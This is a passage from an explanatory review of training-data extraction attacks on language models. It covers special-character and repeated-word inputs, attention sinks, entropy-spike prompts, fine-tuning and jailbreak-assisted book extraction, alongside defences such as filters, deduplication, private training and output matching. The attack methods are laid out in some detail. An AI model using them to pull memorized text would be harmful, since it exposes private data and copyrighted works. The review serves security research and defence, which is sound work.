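Their tests also suggest a basic problem with using SCA for this purpose, because the prompts can skew the estimates. When Luo and colleagues replaced the neutral prompts with coding prompts, the overlap fell from 95 to 67 percent for that LLaMA model and from 94 to 23 percent for OLMo-1B. Brackets and # signs are common in code, so SCA's inputs probably skew the output similarly. Luo and colleagues warn that conversational training can also distort the estimates, and most of the models in the SCA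 study were chat models.

Hayase and colleagues avoided prompts altogether by studying tokenizers, which many companies publish even when the model is closed. The usual way to build a tokenizer is to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, merge it into a new token, and repeat. The order of the merges therefore contains information about the text. If the pair m was merged at a given step, then for every other pair q,

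Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(q),

where αᵢ is the unknown share of category i and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in sample text from that category at that step. A computer then finds the shares that best satisfy these conditions over thousands of merges. In tests with five kinds of English text and code in known proportions, the typical error was only about one percentage point.

The method is limited because a company may build its tokenizer from different text than it uses to train the model. For the first LLaMA, whose tokenizer Llama 2 reuses, the method estimated that books made up 23 percent of the tokenizer's training text, while Meta reported 4.5 percent for the model's.

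With that caution, the tokenizer estimates differ sharply from SCA's. ChatGPT's replies suggested that it was trained mainly on articles in many languages, but Hayase and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5's tokenizer data was 63 percent code and only 3 percent non-English text. Gemini's replies suggested that it was trained on more code than ChatGPT, but its tokenizer data probably contained less, about 26 percent, judging by the related tokenizer of Gemma, Google's family of open models.

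## Why meaningless input can release memorized text, and what defends against it

There are two main explanations for why rows of symbols or repeated words make a model produce unrelated text. Bai and colleagues attribute it to control tokens, which mark things like spaces and new lines. Later research on open models attributes it to attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a very large share of a model's attention. The evidence for attention sinks is much better, but they explain only why the model produces unrelated text, not why some of that text is memorized.

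### Control tokens

Bai and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities after SCA sequences, random sequences, and ordinary articles and code. SCA sequences made control tokens more likely. Like articles and code, they also concentrated the probability on fewer tokens than random sequences did.

The researchers concluded that the model first produces a stretch of control tokens. When it eventually picks a meaningful token, it may continue with training text that fits the pattern so far. They think this also explains the repeated-word attack, in which the repeated word fills the same role as the control tokens.

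SCA-LB tests the idea by making tokens at the start of the model's vocabulary more likely (130 tokens, according to the revised paper of 20 May 2024). With 600 inputs, the number of extracted items rose from 32 to 54 on Llama-2-7B and from 5 to 53 on Code Llama-7B. The paper reports a two- to tenfold gain on Llama-2, but these counts give 1.7 times for Llama-2 and about 11 times for Code Llama.

The increase is consistent with the explanation, but the experiment has no control that boosts other tokens by the same amount. Any random disturbance might break a model out of a loop and make it write more varied text. The paper also doesn't report whether anyone matched the extracted items to a source.

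Ko and colleagues later found a more specific signal. They measured the model's uncertainty about each token by its entropy,

Hₜ = −Σᵤ pₜ(u) log pₜ(u),

where pₜ(u) is the probability of token u at position t. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. When Llama 2 70B stopped repeating a word and produced memorized text, its entropy first rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens. Meaningless divergence usually lacked such a strong and lasting spike.

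They then used an optimization program to find inputs that keep entropy high, and extracted verbatim training text from Llama 2 70B at rates of up to 22.2 percent. An entropy spike does not guarantee memorized text, but they found that memorized text did not seem to appear without one. This finding is compatible with the concentrated probabilities in the SCA paper, since a model could be confident while it repeats symbols and uncertain when it leaves the pattern. But it suggests that the moment the model leaves the pattern matters more than the control tokens before it.

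### Replies that do not stop

Bai and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that forcing a model to keep producing meaningless output tends to release memorized data. Their counts of verbose replies, which are repetitive and run to nearly the maximum length, give this claim little support.

| Model | Verbose replies to in-set inputs | Verbose replies to cross-set inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2,048 (18.8%) | 114 (8.4%) |
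| ChatGPT | 735 (6.7%) | 51 (3.8%) |
| Falcon | 125 (1.1%) | 130 (9.6%) |
| ERNIEBot | 19 (0.2%) | 111 (8.2%) |

With in-set inputs, Gemini produced almost three times as many verbose replies as ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had eleven times as many confirmed leaks. The two models differ in many other ways, so comparisons within one model are more informative. Falcon and ERNIEBot produced long output far more often with cross-set inputs than with in-set inputs, but wrote meaningful text much less often. Long output therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful text, let alone memorized text.

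Such replies are still a problem for the company running the model. A model computes its reply one token at a time, so a reply that runs to the length limit can take many times as much computation as a normal one and slow the service for other users. Security researchers call this an energy-latency attack.

Two of the Dropbox engineers who had studied control characters showed that a short request can trigger a long reply. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) used an eight-token request to make a version of GPT-4 write until the connection timed out after ten minutes. By then it had produced over 10,700 tokens, about a third of its limit, so a reply of the maximum length might have taken half an hour. Limits on the length or running time of a reply cap the computation such a request can use, but they do not stop a short reply from leaking data.

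### How repetition creates attention sinks

Current language models process text in a series of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. In an attention layer, a token gathers information from itself and from earlier tokens. For token i, the layer computes

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, for all j ≤ i,

where vⱼ is the information from token j and αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives it. The weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Models typically put the surplus weight on the first token, which adds little to the result. This makes the first token an attention sink, and researchers believe that the arrangement helps models write fluently.

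Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out how Llama-2 creates this sink and how repetition disrupts it:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. This layer gives weight mainly to tokens other than the current one, but the first token has no earlier tokens to draw on. All its weight falls on itself, which leaves a recognizable pattern in its hidden state.
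2. In the second layer, two neurons respond to the pattern and add very large values to the hidden state.
3. Later layers give a token with such large values a very large share of their attention.
4. In a long run of one repeated token, each copy draws almost entirely on identical copies. The result is nearly the same as for a token on its own, so the first layer marks the copies as if each came first, and the same neurons turn them into sinks.

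A short calculation shows why the run has to be long. Suppose a prompt has k ordinary tokens followed by n copies of one token, whose information is v. The layer adds its result to what the token already holds, which gives 2v for a token on its own. For the last copy in the run, the result differs from 2v by

Σⱼ αⱼ(vⱼ − v), for j = 1 to k,

because only the k ordinary tokens contribute anything other than v. Each weight αⱼ is at most e^δ/n, where δ is a constant that depends on the model. If no v is longer than r, the difference is at most 2rk·e^δ/n, which shrinks towards zero as the run grows. Yona and colleagues prove that the same holds after any number of layers.

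They also tested the mechanism directly by switching off the responsible neurons, which shrank the unusually large values for both the first token and the repeated ones. They found such neurons in all four models they examined, although the way the first layer marks the first token was specific to Llama-2. Creating a sink took about 450 repetitions in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

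### What attention sinks explain about SCA

About 95 percent of SCA's main inputs repeat a single character, so they should create sinks. The mechanism also fits two other results: ChatGPT wrote meaningful text more often as inputs grew to about 650 characters, and cross-set inputs, which mix many different characters, performed poorly.

SCA prompts also have no instruction before the symbols, which keeps k small and should make a shorter run sufficient.

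Creating a sink does not always require repeating the same token. In Llama-2, a single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer, is enough to mark many of the tokens. Different heads handle different groups of tokens, and Yona and colleagues created sinks with different tokens from the same group. If brackets or other symbols share a group, this could explain why random mixtures from one SCA set might work. The study did not test those sets or measure how often mixed tokens lead to leaks.

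Attention sinks do not explain why symbols should work better than letters. The choice of token matters, since some words never formed sinks in Llama-2 even after many repetitions, but the researchers did not compare symbols with letters.

This explanation also fits the Llama-3 results poorly. SCA inputs have at most 1,024 characters, far fewer than the 4,000 repetitions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed, yet Llama-3-8B produced 275 meaningful replies. The model could lengthen the run by continuing the row of symbols in its reply, but it would have to add about 3,000 more, so some of these replies probably have another cause.

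The largest gap in this explanation is how an attention sink leads a model to output memorized text, which Yona and colleagues acknowledge remains unclear. In their main example of a leak, the open model Pythia-12B produced a reply about 3D printing that resembles a web page in its training data. The reply paraphrases the page and describes a widely known process, so the model could have written it without memorizing that page.

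### Filters and a patch

Bai and colleagues suggest several defences but tested none of them. For commercial services, they suggest detectors that flag suspicious prompts, or software that rephrases prompts before they reach the model. For open models, they suggest protective instructions, examples of safe replies in the prompt (in-context learning), safety alignment, and adversarial training (training the model on attack inputs). They expect these defences to work if the defender knows which patterns to look for.

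By November 2023, OpenAI had begun refusing prompts that repeated a single token many times. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that the filter missed some other forms of repetition, which still made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge.

One GPT-3.5 reply closely followed the documentation of a public software tool. Four of its sentences shared 112 tokens with the original, with at most 43 in any one sentence. This is strong evidence of memorization, though it may not meet the 50-token test. GPT-4, on which the repeated-word attack had failed, produced a long passage from the Book of Genesis, though not every time.

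The engineers reported the gap on 24 January 2024, and OpenAI confirmed that both results were extracted training data. By 29 January, OpenAI had widened the filter to cover the reported repetition and added a time limit for long requests.

A filter for repeated input could catch most of SCA's main inputs, but the published results provide little evidence either way because the main experiments took place before November 2023. A strict filter would also block some legitimate prompts, since code and plain-text tables often contain long rows of symbols.

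Yona and colleagues instead tried to repair the model. Their patch records a sink neuron's output for the second token in the prompt, which is usually an ordinary token, and uses that value for all later tokens. Only the first token can then become a sink through that neuron.

The patch changed Llama-2's scores on five standard benchmarks only slightly, by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. Llama-1 lost 1.83 points on one benchmark and barely changed on the others. Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on each of the five. The researchers call these changes negligible. They show in sample replies that the patch prevents divergence, but do not report leak rates before and after it. Only someone who can modify the model can apply the patch, and it leaves the memorized text in place.

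### Reducing memorization and checking output

Developers can also try to keep a model from memorizing text, for example by removing duplicates from the training data, because models memorize repeated passages more often. In a related finding, the attack in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tended to recover more of a book if it had more ratings on Goodreads, a book review site (a rank correlation of 0.70).

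Removing exact duplicates would miss many copies. Liu and colleagues searched two large web datasets for long passages they had extracted from models. About 90 percent of the passages over 150 words had no exact match, but only 13 percent had no match when the search ignored capitalization and punctuation. Even removing every duplicate would not prevent all memorization, since GPT-2 had memorized some passages that appeared in only one document.

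Another approach is private training, usually based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can affect the model. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S),

where A is the training method and a smaller ε gives more protection. Developers achieve this by limiting each document's influence and adding noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate. The guarantee weakens when a passage appears in several documents. With ten copies, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε), so private training works best after the removal of duplicates.

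Output matching leaves the memorized text in the model but compares each reply with a stored collection of texts before the user sees it. Unlike an input filter, it does not depend on which prompt caused the leak. Gemini 2.5 Pro has such a check. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it often returned an empty reply with a notice naming the book it had been about to reproduce. But Ahmed and colleagues still extracted most of a novel from the same model. Output matching also can't detect private text that is missing from the stored collection.

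### What researchers can still extract from aligned models

Most of the recent attacks do not use meaningless input. Several rely on fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further on a small set of examples. Some companies sell this as a service, even for models whose inner workings they keep secret.

Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 1,000 documents so that they would continue text instead of answering as assistants. They tried this with ordinary documents from a public dataset and with text that the repeated-word attack had already extracted from ChatGPT. They then gave each model 1,000 short snippets of Wikipedia and counted the replies that contained at least one memorized 50-token passage, excluding text from the fine-tuning data.

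| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary documents | After extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

The experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. They date from late 2023 and early 2024, but research on newer models also shows that alignment mostly hides memorized text.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, then tested them on books outside the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on modern novels, while computer-generated stories had little effect. This suggests that fine-tuning makes text memorized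 in pretraining accessible rather than teaching the models that text.

The headline figures need careful reading because they count any match of five words or more and combine 100 attempts for each excerpt. When the researchers fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, the output covered 49 percent of a book on average, but 77 percent of that coverage came from matches of five to nine words. Passages of 50 words or more made up 5.6 percent of the coverage, or roughly 3 percent of the text. In one of the best cases, passages of 50 words or more in GPT-4o's output covered 69 percent of the novel *Coraline*.

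The same study tested one open model, Llama-3.1-405B, at three stages of training. On this measure, the model reproduced up to 92 percent of a book after pretraining. Training it to follow instructions cut the figure to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning then raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent.

Ahmed and colleagues extracted text without fine-tuning by giving a model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Their measure was stricter, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. From the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent with Grok 3 and 4.0 percent with GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT models first required a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them by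 risk. Most attempts on other books recovered 10 percent or less. In December 2025, 90 days after the researchers notified the companies, the method still worked on some of the systems.

The closest successor to SCA is the high-entropy attack by Ko and colleagues, which also uses meaningless input. On aligned models, they combined it with fine-tuning on questions paired with wrong answers. The combination extracted verbatim text from Llama 3-Instruct 70B at a rate of up to 18.8 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning under similar conditions.

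Counts of verbatim text may also understate what a model has memorized. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri found that models had only partly memorized about 90 percent of training sequences. In these sequences, the correct token often ranks just below the model's first choice at a few positions. By comparing the model's token probabilities with those of a second model, they recovered some sequences in which one or two of the last ten tokens would otherwise have been wrong. The method works only if the service reveals token probabilities and the attacker already has the preceding text.
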